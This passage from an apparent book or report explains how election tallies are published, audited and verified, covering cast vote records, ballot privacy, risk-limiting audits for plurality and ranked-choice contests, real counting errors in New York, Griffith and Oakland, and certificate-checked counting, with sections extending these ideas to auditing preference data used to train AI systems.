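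The length of a tally also differs from the amount that voters have to communicate. Conitzer and Sandholm placed STV among the rules that require less communication, because officials can ask for later choices only when they need them. Polling places could similarly save effort by counting in rounds. Each would report its first choices, wait to hear which alternative came last overall, and then recount. With ten alternatives, this takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 counts from each polling place, over nine rounds. But every polling place would have to keep its ballots and staff ready, and if late ballots changed the first elimination, all of them might have to start again.

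### New York's test ballots

New York City avoids this by combining electronic records of its ballots in one central system. Its 2021 Democratic mayoral primary was its first citywide primary with ranked-choice voting. The City (2021) described a 13-candidate contest with at least a million voters, each of whom could rank up to five candidates. If voters had ranked all 13, an STV tally would have needed 53,248 counts. The limit of five choices reduces this to about 10,300. For a district with a few hundred ballots, listing the ballots takes less space than listing these counts.

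On election night, 22 June, the Board of Elections published only first choices, and Eric Adams led by nine points. A week later, it published a round-by-round count in which Adams finished two points ahead of Kathryn Garcia. According to CBS News (2021), this count contained about 940,000 votes, but the Board had reported about 800,000 on election night. Adams publicly asked for an explanation, and the Board withdrew the results within hours. Its staff had forgotten to clear about 135,000 test ballots from the system. Connecticut Public's *The 'Human Error' That's Snarling The New York City Mayor's Race* (2021) reported that a corrected count the next day again gave Adams a narrow lead.

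The mistake showed up in the number of ballots, which is easy to add up even in an STV election. An error that changed only second and third choices would not have affected that number or any of the first-choice counts. To catch such an error, outsiders need to see the rankings, and someone has to compare them with the paper ballots.

### Publishing every ballot

Many election offices therefore publish a cast vote record, which lists how each ballot was marked but not who cast it. Anyone can download the file and repeat the STV count. The New York City Board of Elections' *PRIMARY* (2026) page has these files for the June 2026 primary, many of them divided by election district. Kuriwaki and colleagues list Alaska, Georgia, Maryland and San Francisco among the places that publish ballot records, while officials in Indiana, Missouri and South Carolina have refused requests for them.

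Officials who refuse usually say that people could work out how individuals voted. This can happen when a district has very few voters, because public registers show who voted there. The Fulcrum's *Some NYC voters' ballot choices revealed by officials' latest error* reports that researchers identified the choices of 378 New Yorkers, including the mayor's son, after the 2021 primary. They were the only voters in their precincts. The Board usually merged such precincts with larger ones but had not done so this time. Election officials said the law didn't allow it.

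Kuriwaki and colleagues measured the risk in Maricopa County, Arizona, for the 2020 general election, which did not use rankings. Publishing every ballot record would have revealed at least one choice made by each of 3,492 voters, or 0.17 percent. The county's existing reports already revealed a choice for 0.05 percent of voters. Most of the additional risk came from unusual kinds of ballot, such as provisional ones, which officials could group together. Hiding details for small groups also works, but to protect everyone, the county would have had to hide them for every group of up to 31 voters, affecting more than 11,000 ballots that were not at risk. North Carolina adds secret random numbers to some of its published results. This protects privacy but defeats the purpose of adding up the tallies, because the totals may show the wrong winner, as the state warns.

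Ranked ballots create a further risk, because a long ranking can identify the voter who cast it. *Votes Can Be Confidently Bought in Some Ranked Ballot Elections* (Williams, Baltz and Stewart, 2024) explains how a vote buyer could give each paid voter a different ranking with the buyer's candidate on top, then look for those rankings in the published results. With 13 candidates and five places, there are about 18,000 ways to fill the places below the buyer's candidate, including ones that skip places. In a district of 500 voters, nearly all of these rankings would otherwise go unused. The lower choices don't hurt the buyer's candidate under STV, because they count only if that candidate has already lost, but under Borda they would give points to rivals.

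Williams and colleagues have no evidence that anyone has bought votes this way, though a voter in Aspen, Colorado, used the published rankings to find his own ballot. Most of the STV elections they examined had too few candidates for the scheme to work. In half of them, voters used about 98 percent or more of the possible rankings. When there are many candidates, officials can limit how many a voter may rank, leave skipped places out of the records, or publish rankings only for larger areas.

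Publishing the full STV tally instead of the ballots would not remove the risk. Anyone could use repeated subtraction to work out how many ballots placed exactly a given set of rivals above each candidate, and a vote buyer could use those sets as signatures. A pairwise table reveals much less about any one voter, except in very small districts. Xia and Conitzer point out that officials could protect privacy by discarding the individual votes after summarizing them, but this would make the winner harder to verify later.

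### Adding up preferences for an AI system

The work on vote compilation does not discuss AI training, so applying its definitions there is an inference. The simplest case is a fixed list of responses. In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI had members of the public rank four responses to each prompt, and a pairwise table for four responses has only 12 counts. If organizations in several countries asked about the same responses, each could publish its table. Outsiders could then add the tables and compute the winner under Borda, Copeland, Kemeny or maximal lotteries, since these methods depend only on pairwise counts.

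Reward models trained separately on each group do not combine in this way. Suppose three groups of 100 annotators compare Answer with Decline, and 99 people in the first group prefer Answer but 20 in each of the others do. Then 139 of the 300 prefer Answer, so Decline wins. Bradley–Terry training puts Answer ahead by 4.60 in the first group and behind by 1.39 in each of the others. Averaging these scores puts Answer ahead by 0.61, which would mean that 65 percent of annotators prefer it.

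In this small example, outsiders could work backward from the scores and group sizes to the original counts, then add those. They can't generally do this with a neural network, whose parameters mix information from many comparisons. Publishing a count for each pair of responses would be accurate but would save little space, because annotators typically compare a given pair only once or a few times. To check a reward model, outsiders would need the training code, enough computing power to repeat the training, and nearly the whole dataset, including the text of the responses. Even then, they might get slightly different scores unless the developer also published the random choices made during training.

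Anthropic's public constitution is an intermediate case. Once each participant's opinion group is known, each group's votes on a statement are easy to add. But the groups came from participants' voting patterns, so nobody could reconstruct them from the totals for each statement.

Publishing individual annotators' answers creates the same privacy problem as publishing long rankings. Twenty choices between two responses can form more than a million patterns, so one person's answers could easily be unique. Developers can break up the pattern without changing any pairwise count by removing the identifiers that link a person's answers. But outsiders then can't use repeated answers from the same person as evidence of how strongly people feel.

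## Checking an outcome by sampling the ballots

Anyone who downloads a file of ballot records can repeat the count, but if the scanners misread the paper, every repetition will produce the same wrong winner. To find that kind of error, someone has to look at the paper ballots, and a risk-limiting audit does this with a random sample. Officials keep adding ballots to the sample until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand.

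### Starting from the assumption that the winner lost

Since 1965, California has required counties to hand-count the ballots in 1 percent of their precincts. The statistician Philip Stark explained in *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits* (2008) why this catches gross malfunctions but can't confirm a close result. Suppose a contest covers 500 precincts and errors in ten of them are enough to change the winner. A random sample of five precincts has a 90 percent chance of missing all ten. No fixed percentage short of 100 works for every contest. Statistical methods before Stark's didn't cover what to do when a hand count turned up a few small errors, as it routinely does.

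Stark treated the audit as a test of the hypothesis that the reported outcome is wrong. Officials may stop only when the sample gives them strong grounds to reject that hypothesis, so a lack of evidence of error isn't enough. Otherwise they draw more ballots and may end up counting them all by hand, which is the only way the audit can overturn the reported outcome.

The risk limit, written α, is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a risk limit of 5 percent, a wrongly reported winner has at least a 95 percent chance of facing a full hand count and losing. The chance that the final result is wrong also depends on how often the machines get the winner wrong, though people often confuse it with the risk limit, as MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* points out. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009)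 describes the first trials, which covered four elections in three California counties in 2008.

### BRAVO, one ballot at a time

The most widely tried method comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*. It is a ballot-polling audit, which means that auditors read randomly drawn paper ballots without looking up how the machine recorded them. For each losing candidate, let s be the winner's reported share of the votes cast for either of the two. The auditors start a running score T at 1 and update it after each ballot:

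- If the ballot is for the winner, they multiply T by 2s.
- If it is for the loser, they multiply T by 2(1 − s).
- If it is for neither, they leave T alone.

The auditors stop when T reaches 1/α. If the winner reportedly beat the loser by 55 percent to 45, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9, and with a 5 percent risk limit T has to reach 20. That takes at least 32 ballots, even if every one of them is for the winner.

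The score T behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar. If the two candidates really tied, each ballot is equally likely to multiply T by 1.1 or 0.9, so the game is fair. A gambler who plays fair games and never borrows has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even lower. This limit applies to the whole game, so auditors can check T after every ballot and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

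When there are several losing candidates, auditors keep a separate score for each and stop only when every score has reached 20. They don't need a stricter limit to account for the extra tests. If the reported outcome is wrong, at least one reported loser beat the reported winner, and the audit can confirm the wrong outcome only if that candidate's score reaches 20 by luck.

Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, give a formula for the average number of ballots when the reported shares are correct:

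[ln(1/α) + ½ ln(2s)] / [p ln(2s) + q ln(2 − 2s)],

where p and q are the winner's and loser's shares of all ballots. In a two-candidate race with a ten-point lead, this comes to about 608 ballots at a 5 percent risk limit. With a one-point lead, it comes to about 60,000. As in the search for an unknown winner, the size of the electorate doesn't appear in the formula. Most statewide contests are not very close. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected sample for 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was 307 ballots.

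BRAVO works badly when the right candidate won by less than the machines reported. If the machines report 60 percent for the winner and the true figure is 52, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, and a typical hundred ballots take T from 1 down to about 0.3. The audit will probably end in a full hand count, even though the reported winner really won. Stark's *ALPHA* (2022) generalizes BRAVO to avoid this. It revises its estimate of the winner's share as auditors examine ballots, and in some examples it needs about 100,000 times fewer ballots than BRAVO. Auditors can also use it when they never draw the same ballot twice.

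Another improvement suits officials' practice of fetching ballots in large batches. *PROVIDENCE* (2022) presents a test for audits done in rounds that doesn't require officials to fix every round's size in advance. Rhode Island's Board of Elections has used it.

### Comparing each ballot with its machine record

A comparison audit also draws ballots at random, but auditors check each one against the machine's record of that ballot, so it needs far fewer ballots than ballot polling. If a reported one-point lead is false, the machines must have misrecorded at least one ballot in 200, and several hundred random comparisons will probably find one. Ballot polling has to detect a one-point difference from the votes alone, which is harder because votes vary greatly from one ballot to the next.

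Blom and colleagues use a method in which auditors keep a running number P that starts at 1, and stop when it falls to the risk limit α. For each matching ballot, they multiply P by 1 − μ/2.2, where μ is the winner's lead as a fraction of all ballots and 2.2 includes a small safety factor. With no errors, the audit needs about 2.2 × ln(1/α) / μ ballots.

| Reported lead | Ballot polling | Comparison, if all records match |
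|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 153 | 33 |
| 10 points | 608 | 66 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 660 |
| 0.1 points | 6 million | 6,600 |

When the lead shrinks by a factor of ten, the polling sample grows a hundredfold and the comparison sample only tenfold. Machine errors increase the comparison sample. The worst kind is a ballot for the runner-up that the machine recorded as a vote for the winner, which multiplies P by an extra factor of 11. To offset one such error, auditors need about 50 more matching ballots if the lead is ten points, and about 530 if it is one point.

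The drawback is that the voting system must keep a separate record of every ballot, and auditors must be able to match each record to the right piece of paper. Many older machines report only subtotals for batches of ballots. Stark (2023) developed ONEAudit, a method that can combine batch subtotals with whatever individual records exist. Georgia's 2022 audit examined more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark estimates that ONEAudit would have needed about 1,300.

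*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) describes a method in which auditors pick a paper ballot at random and then look up the record with the identifier printed on it, reversing the usual order. Two ballots with the same identifier could hide an error, so the method tests for duplicates beforehand and reserves part of the risk limit for the chance that this test misses them.

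### How the voting rule changes the audit

Some rules are almost as easy to audit as plurality. Under Borda, auditors subtract the points each ballot gives a particular rival from the points it gives the winner, and test whether the average difference is above zero. ALPHA covers Borda and every other rule based on points.

If the reported winner is a Condorcet winner, auditors can treat each of its head-to-head comparisons as a two-candidate race. In a large electorate divided like the original nine voters, Warn's narrower majority is five to four over Answer, and BRAVO would confirm it with about 490 ballots. With ten alternatives, nine such tests are enough for any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, including Kemeny, and the auditors don't have to search through rankings. If a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, the auditors would have to show that the official Kemeny ranking has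 fewer disagreements than every ranking with a different winner, of which there are more than three million for ten alternatives.

STV presents a similar difficulty. Under plurality, auditors can read the winner's lead off the totals. Under STV, changing a few ballots in an early round can alter every later one, and computing the margin of victory is NP-hard in general. The obvious alternative is to audit each elimination as a separate contest, but this can waste enormous effort. Blom and colleagues give an example with five candidates, here called A to E:

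| Ballots | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A | none |
| 6,000 | B | none |
| 3,000 | C | B |
| 2,000 | C | A |
| 500 | D | none |
| 499 | E | none |

E is eliminated first, one vote behind D. Confirming that elimination by ballot polling would take an expected 13 million draws from 22,000 ballots, which in practice means counting them all. However, A wins regardless of the order in which D and E are eliminated.

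Four other facts are enough to prove that A won. The first three are that A must outlast C, D and E, because A starts with 10,000 votes and they could never collect more than 5,000, 500 and 499 respectively while A remains in the race. The fourth is that A beats B by 12,000 to 9,000 once the others are gone. Together these facts exclude all 96 orders of elimination that end with a different winner. The fourth is the hardest to confirm, and by the BRAVO formula, confirming it takes a sample of about 310 ballots.

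RAIRE is an algorithm that finds such sets of facts, called assertions. It works backward from the final round through the possible orders of elimination, and looks for the assertion that excludes each group of orders with the least auditing. Blom and colleagues ran simulated audits on 26 real instant-runoff elections in the United States and Australia. RAIRE found its assertions in under a minute for all but one of them, and that one took about two minutes. These are the average samples for five of the elections at a 5 percent risk limit, as shares of the ballots cast:

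| Election | Candidates | Margin of victory | Ballot polling | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | 34% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | 9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 11 | 0.8% | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| San Leandro mayor, 2010 | 7 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 2.8% |
| Gosford, New South Wales, 2015 | 6 | 0.2% | full count | 3.2% |

The sample size depends little on the number of candidates and much more on the margin. These figures assume that every machine record is right. When the researchers introduced errors into about 1 percent of the records, the comparison sample for Gosford rose from 3.2 to 16.3 percent of the ballots, but most of the other samples barely changed. *You can do RLAs for IRV* (2020) demonstrates the method on San Francisco's district attorney race.

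RAIRE chooses its assertions from the machine records before anyone draws a ballot. It therefore can't be used in most Australian lower-house elections, where officials count by hand and no such records exist. Where records exist but contain many errors, an assertion may be false even though the right candidate won, and the audit then leads to an unnecessary full count.

*Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called AWAIRE that needs no machine records. For every order of elimination that would produce a different winner, AWAIRE lists requirements that must all hold if that order is the true one, such as "B has more votes than A when only those two remain". Refuting one requirement excludes the order. Each requirement has its own running score like BRAVO's T, and AWAIRE combines the scores for each order into a weighted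 average. It gives more weight to the scores that are growing fastest, because the sample so far shows that those requirements are the easiest to refute. The weights depend only on ballots already drawn, so if the order is true, the combined score is still not expected to rise with the next ballot.

The first version tracked every order separately and could handle only six candidates, who have 600 such orders. With 36 candidates there are about 4 × 10⁴¹. *Improving the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive Audits of IRV Elections* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that first checks whether each losing candidate could have won at all. If the sample can't exclude a candidate, the program splits that case by possible runner-up, and then by earlier rounds. This version handled real elections with up to 36 candidates and artificial ones with up to 55. A few hundred ballots can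 often exclude nearly all the possible outcomes, large groups at a time.

Elections that use STV to fill several seats are much harder to audit. When a candidate exceeds the quota needed to win a seat, their ballots transfer to the voters' next choices at reduced value. If the quota is 1,000 and a candidate has 1,200 votes, for example, all 1,200 ballots may transfer at one sixth of a vote each. An error in that candidate's total therefore changes the value of every transferred ballot.

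*A First Approach to Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2021), by Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, covered only two-seat contests, as did *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections* (2024), by Blom and colleagues. *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2025), by Blom, Ek and colleagues, extends the approach to contests with more seats, provided that at least one candidate wins a seat in the first round. The researchers tried it on more than 500 Scottish council elections with three or four seats. They were much less likely to find an audit that confirmed every winner as the number of seats grew, but they could quite often confirm most of the winners.

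### Where officials use these audits

According to MIT Election Lab, thirty-six US states required traditional audits as of August 2026, which usually check a fixed share of the ballots or machines, and seven required risk-limiting audits. Six more had run pilots of risk-limiting audits, and another three let officials choose them. These last three groups add up to 16 states, the same total that the Movement Advancement Project (2026) gives. Colorado was the first state to require risk-limiting audits. Every county there has had to conduct one after each primary and general election since 2017, according to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*.

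In Virginia, if an audit reaches a full hand count, that count replaces the machine result. But the Code of Virginia's *Risk-limiting audits* excludes any contest in which the top two candidates finish within one percentage point of each other. This reduces the work, since close contests need the largest samples, but a small counting error is also most likely to change the winner in those contests. Candidates may still be able to get a recount.

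Georgia hand-counted all of its roughly five million presidential ballots after the 2020 election, whose outcome Donald Trump disputed. The count confirmed Joe Biden's win but put his lead at 12,284 votes, over 1,000 fewer than first reported. With a lead that small, a ballot-polling audit with a 5 percent risk limit would have needed about a million ballots on average, and a comparison audit with accurate records about 2,700. Many people called Georgia's count a risk-limiting audit. Stark disagreed in *Georgia’s Hand Count of 2020 ballots was No Risk-Limiting Audit*, granting that it served a purpose but not that it was a good audit.

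### What would stand in for the paper

Ek and colleagues warn that without a complete and trustworthy set of ballots, no audit has any guaranteed chance of catching a wrong outcome. Voting machines must therefore leave a paper trail that their software can't alter, and MIT Election Lab lists Louisiana as the only state still using electronic machines without one. Officials must also show that nobody has added, removed or replaced ballots. An audit checks only the counting, so it will confirm a result that fake participants produced.

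AI training usually has no independent record like the paper ballot. Annotators' choices go into the developer's database, and if that is the only copy, auditors who sample it can only compare the database with itself. Asking the annotators again wouldn't show whether the database had been altered, because people sometimes change their minds, and an auditor couldn't tell those cases from altered labels. An independent record has to be made when each person answers. For example, the annotation platform could give them a signed receipt or send a copy of the answer to an outside body.

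With such a record, auditors could run a comparison audit on the labels. For one big public question, the election figures would apply, so about 66 matching labels would confirm a ten-point lead, however many people had answered. But AI training usually involves thousands of small contests. If 100 annotators compare two responses to one prompt and the leading response is ten points ahead, auditors would have to check most of the 100 labels, then do the same for the next prompt.

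Auditors could instead check the dataset as a whole. If 300 randomly drawn labels all match the independent record, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the labels are wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on how close the result is. An error rate of 0.003 percent can change the leader on Chatbot Arena, and auditors would have to check about 100,000 labels to rule out a rate that low.

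Even with accurate labels, outsiders would need evidence that the developer trained the model on them, and sampling can help provide it. Hengrui Jia, Nicolas Papernot and their coauthors proposed a method called proof-of-learning in 2021. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training there and checks that the result comes close to the next saved copy. The verifier has to accept small differences because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, and other researchers have used that tolerance to forge convincing records. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed further checks on which data a developer had used.

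The equivalent of a full hand count would be repeating the training run, which few outsiders could afford. It also isn't obvious what this would confirm, because a trained model doesn't come with a definite claim to test, as an election does when a named candidate is declared the winner. A developer could make such a claim, for example that on a published list of prompts the model gives the response most annotators preferred at least 90 percent of the time. Auditors could then test it on prompts drawn at random from the list, without repeating any training, as long as they could trust the record of what the annotators preferred.

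## The case for simple rules and the case for machine-checked proofs

Few voters could run a risk-limiting audit or confirm a solver's output themselves. Some people conclude that public decisions should use only rules simple enough for ordinary citizens to check. Others reply that a complicated count can come with evidence that is easier to check than the count itself.

### The argument from public checking

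The case for simplicity runs as follows:

1. A collective decision has authority over people only if they can check that it followed the agreed rule.
2. Most people can check only simple procedures.
3. So a decision reached by a complex rule lacks authority, or at least has less of it.

Philosophers have long argued that legitimate power must be public. Immanuel Kant held in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle couldn't survive being made public. John Rawls wanted everyone in a just society to know its principles and to know that others accept them. Andrew Williams, writing about Rawls in 1998, proposed a stricter test that also requires people to be able to tell what a rule requires in particular cases and whether others are obeying it. A count that nobody outside the election office can repeat fails this test, even if the officials are honest. G.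 A. Cohen objected that a principle can be just even if nobody can verify compliance with it. That may be true of justice, but an election also has to settle a dispute between people who distrust each other.

Philosophers disagree about who must be able to check a rule. Thomas Christiano argues that democracy must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves with reasonable effort. John Danaher warned in 2016 of "algocracy", in which algorithms make public decisions that people can no longer understand or take part in. Seth Lazar argues that those who exercise power through opaque computer systems must be able to explain it, so that reasonably competent members of the community can judge whether it is legitimate. On Lazar's view, a complex rule could be acceptable if enough competent outsiders can check it. The argument for simplicity depends on the stronger claim that each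 citizen must be able to check the rule personally.

Germany's highest court has made that stronger claim about elections. In the 2005 federal election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by Nedap. The machines stored the votes only in electronic memory, and the interior ministry refused to release the test reports, citing trade secrets. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) declared their use in the election unconstitutional. It required that citizens be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

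The court reasoned that outsiders can hardly detect errors in software, and that one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it. Official testing, seals, criminal penalties and published source code could not make up for this, because only specialists can evaluate a technical test, and the test takes place long before the vote. A computer could still meet the court's standard if it also printed a paper record for each voter to inspect and for officials to keep for a later count. The court left open whether other techniques might also meet the standard.

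A Kemeny election on paper ballots would only partly meet this standard. Citizens could recount the pairwise results by hand and add up the official ranking's disagreements, but they would need expertise to confirm that no other ranking has fewer. It is unclear whether that would be unconstitutional, because the judgment concerns how votes are recorded and counted and doesn't limit how complicated the voting rule may be. In 2023 the same court voted five to three to uphold a seat-allocation formula that few voters could have followed. The dissenters thought voters should be able to understand it.

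### Wrong winners in Griffith and Oakland

In 2012 the town of Griffith in New South Wales, Australia, elected its council using a partly random form of STV. When a candidate exceeds the quota, officials transfer the surplus by drawing ballots at random from the last batch the candidate received, so the same ballots can elect different people if they are counted again.

Conway, Blom and colleagues (2016), in *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting*, wrote their own counting program from the electoral commission's published specification and ran it a million times for each contest in the state. In Griffith, their results didn't match the commission's. Paul Rossetto, a candidate there, had 83 ballots from earlier rounds when 99 more took him over the quota. By the researchers' reading of the rules, only the 99 should have been available for transfer, but the official program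 used all 182. Most of the transferred votes went to Alison Balind, who beat Rina Mercuri to the last seat. The researchers calculated that the error cut Mercuri's chance of winning from about 91 percent to about 10 percent.

The specification contradicted itself. One passage limited the transfer to the batch that took the candidate over the quota, while the pseudocode below it included earlier batches. An expert had certified that the specification matched the law, and a testing company had certified that the software matched the specification, but neither noticed the contradiction. Conway and colleagues found it only after days of trying to reconcile the two sets of results. The commission corrected its program, but Balind was already on the council. According to The Area News' *Mercuri robbed*, she learned of the error in a phone call from the acting electoral commissioner. When the researchers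 checked the state's 2016 elections, they found two new errors, but they think neither changed who won.

A single software setting caused the error in the November 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California, where three candidates ran under instant-runoff voting. If a voter left the first-choice column blank, the program should have moved the ballot to the voter's next choice at once. The Alameda County Registrar of Voters' *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally* explains that the software was set to suspend such ballots instead, which kept 235 of them out of the first round.

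In that round, Mike Hutchinson trailed Pecolia Manigo by 29 votes and was eliminated, and Nick Resnick then beat Manigo. According to a FairVote staff member's account on Election Law Blog, the suspended ballots included 80 votes for Hutchinson and 14 for Manigo, so Hutchinson should have been 37 votes ahead. With Manigo eliminated instead, most of her supporters' next choices went to Hutchinson, who beat Resnick.

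FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, found the error by running its own software on the county's cast vote records. The county released those records only after certifying Resnick as the winner, according to Alameda Post's *County Supervisors Tighten Election Procedures*. The registrar confirmed the mistake within a week and, according to Ballotpedia's *Tallying error in Oakland, Calif., led to inaccurate election results* (2023), acknowledged it publicly on 28 December. The correction also caused distrust, and Resnick's lawyer complained to Local News Matters that the registrar had run the new count without telling anyone or allowing observers. Burbank (2023) reports in *With no one available to recount the ballots* that Resnick later stopped contesting the result and resigned, and that a judge found a manual recount unnecessary. In October 2024 the county told the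 registrar to publish the records before certifying future elections.

Sometimes officials find such errors themselves. InDaily's *Councillors ‘incorrectly’ elected after computer error* (2023) reports that a wrong software setting put two people on a local council in South Australia in 2022. The state's electoral commission discovered the error more than a year after the election, while preparing for a court case about a different council.

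These cases give some support to simple rules, because plurality has no surpluses to transfer and no eliminations, so a program for it has fewer special cases to get wrong. But STV is quick to compute, so the errors are not evidence against NP-hard rules in particular. The Kemeny rule, which is NP-hard, can be stated in one sentence and has no transfers either, though it needs a policy for incomplete ballots. Clerical mistakes also affect simple rules. The test ballots that New York forgot to delete in 2021 would have made a plurality count wrong too.

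Certifiers missed the error in Griffith, and Oakland's voters had no way to see the one there. In both places, outsiders found the error by running their own programs on the ballot data. Checking by outsiders fits Lazar's standard better than the German court's, but it left the public dependent on a few specialists who happened to look.

### Why a Kemeny ranking is hard to confirm

People cannot check a Kemeny count by repeating it if the computation takes too long, and there may be no short proof that the official ranking is optimal. In *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) proved that deciding whether a given ranking is optimal is coNP-complete, as Olivier Hudry had conjectured.

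If every optimal ranking had a short certificate of its optimality, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. To prove that every possible ranking has more than k disagreements, it would be enough to give an optimal ranking and its certificate. Anyone could then check the certificate and count that ranking's disagreements to confirm that even the best ranking has more than k. Deciding whether every ranking has more than k disagreements is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP would also have short certificates.

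The proof of coNP-completeness starts from networks. A cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link, and it is coNP-complete to tell whether a given cover is the smallest possible. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra turn each point v into two alternatives, v and v′, with a majority for v over v′. A link between v and w adds a majority for v′ over w and one for w′ over v. Together these majorities form a cycle:

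v beats v′, v′ beats w, w beats w′, and w′ beats v.

Overruling the majority for v over v′ breaks every cycle that passes through v, just as adding v to a cover covers every link at v. Breaking all the cycles by overruling the fewest majorities therefore corresponds to finding the smallest cover. The proof uses two voters to create each majority for some x over some y. One ranks x first, y second, and the rest in a fixed order, while the other ranks the rest in reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both prefer x to y, and their preferences cancel out on every other pair.

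This construction needs two voters for every majority, but Madarasi shows that recognition is still coNP-complete with only three voters. Deciding whether a given alternative comes first in some Kemeny ranking is also as hard with three voters as finding the winner under Lewis Carroll's rule.

These theorems show that some profiles have no short certificate, assuming NP and coNP differ, but many profiles do have one. In the nine-voter cycle, for example, every ranking overrules at least one majority, so a ranking that overrules only the smallest majority must be optimal.

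The same reasoning works with more alternatives, and Peters applies it to the six blocks in the three-voter hardness proof. The majorities there include the cycles D–A–B, E–B–C and F–C–D, no two of which share a pair. Every order must overrule at least one majority in each cycle, so it must overrule at least three in total. The order ABCDEF overrules exactly three, so it is optimal.

When cycles overlap, a solver can split a majority's margin among several of them. If the solver's first linear program gives only zeros and ones, a mathematical result called duality guarantees that a short list of weights can prove no ranking does better. If the solver has to branch, each branch needs its own proof, and the number of branches can grow exponentially.

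Some solvers can record all of this in a log for others to check. Solvers for SAT, a class of yes-or-no logic problems, routinely produce such proof logs, and one from 2016 took up about 200 terabytes. In 2017 Kevin Cheung, Ambros Gleixner and Daniel Steffy published a similar format for integer programs. With such a log, citizens no longer have to trust the solver, but they must still trust the much smaller program that checks the log and the table of pairwise results given to the solver. Leading commercial solvers use rounded arithmetic and normally produce no such log.

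### Rules with short certificates

The Schulze rule uses the same table of pairwise results as the Kemeny rule, but its results are easy to confirm. It compares chains of majorities, where each chain is as strong as its weakest majority. An alternative wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back to it.

In the nine-voter cycle, Answer beats Warn by 5 and Warn beats Decline by 3, so Answer has a chain of strength 5 to Warn and one of strength 3 to Decline. The only majority that leads out of the group containing Warn and Decline is Decline's over Answer, by 1, so no chain from either rival back to Answer can be stronger than 1. This proves that Answer wins, and a patient reader can check the proof in a minute.

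With more alternatives, the evidence again consists of chains and groups. *Schulze Voting as Evidence Carrying Computation* (Pattinson and Tiwari, 2017) describes a program that produces evidence for each result, so nobody needs to trust that the program ran correctly. An STV count can also produce such evidence. *Vote Counting as Mathematical Proof* (Pattinson, 2015) treats a count as a series of steps, each applying one rule to the previous step's result, and the list of steps is the certificate.

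A rule that is hard to explain can therefore be easy to check, as Schulze is, and Kemeny is the reverse. The need for public checking is a reason to prefer rules like Schulze, though people may reject a rule they can't understand, whatever evidence comes with it. Plurality is easy to explain and to check, but in the original nine-voter profile it elects Answer, which five of the nine voters like least.

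### What verified programs prove

If officials publish every ballot, anyone with a counting program can repeat an STV count. Conway and colleagues say that writing such a program took only a couple of days, though testing it properly takes longer. Citizens who can't program have to trust someone who can, but they can choose whom, and rival parties can each run their own count. Everyone must still trust that the published file matches the paper ballots, which a statistical audit tests. Conway and colleagues worry more about the software that produces this file than about the counting program, because outsiders may be unable to detect a mistake in it.

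*Verified Certificate Checking for Counting Votes* (Ghale, Pattinson and colleagues, 2018) offers a stronger guarantee. The counting program can be secret or badly written, as long as it outputs a certificate for a separate checker to test. The researchers proved that the checker accepts a certificate exactly when every step in it follows their formal definition of STV, and the proof covers the checker's machine code. This took much less work than verifying a counting program would have, and the checker was fast enough for real Australian elections.

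In a small example, five voters fill two seats from candidates A, B and C, with a quota of 8/3. A has three first choices and is elected, while B and C have one each. A's surplus is 1/3, so A's three ballots each transfer at a weight of 1/9. Two go to C and one to B, which gives C 11/9 and B 10/9. B is eliminated and C takes the second seat. The certificate lists the ballots in each pile at every stage, much as party observers would see them at a hand count.

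Other researchers verify the counting program itself. In *Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny*, Büttner, Dießl and colleagues (2025) present programs for Borda, instant-runoff voting, STV and score voting, in which voters give each candidate a number. They wrote the programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For instant-runoff voting, they proved that any winner the program returns satisfies a formal definition of winning, and that when it returns no winner, no candidate satisfies the definition. Users must still trust the tools that translate the Dafny code into ordinary programming languages.

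They must also trust the definition, because two programs that elect different winners could each come with a flawless proof. This instant-runoff program eliminates all candidates tied for last place at once. Suppose A has 40 first choices, B and C have 30 each, and B's and C's supporters all prefer each other's candidate to A. The program eliminates B and C together, and A wins. If it broke the tie and eliminated only C, B would win 60 to 40.

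Formal verification might not have prevented the errors in Griffith and Oakland for the same reason. If programmers had based their proof on the pseudocode in the New South Wales specification, they would have proved the wrong count correct. In Oakland, the program ran as configured. An independent checker would have caught that error, but only if its definition of the count handled blank first choices as the city's charter requires.

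### Proving a tally without showing the ballots

Repeating a count requires published ballots, and long rankings can reveal who cast them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zeeperio* (Malhotra, Essex and Clark, 2026) applies the idea to Scantegrity II, a paper voting system that Takoma Park, Maryland, has used in city elections.

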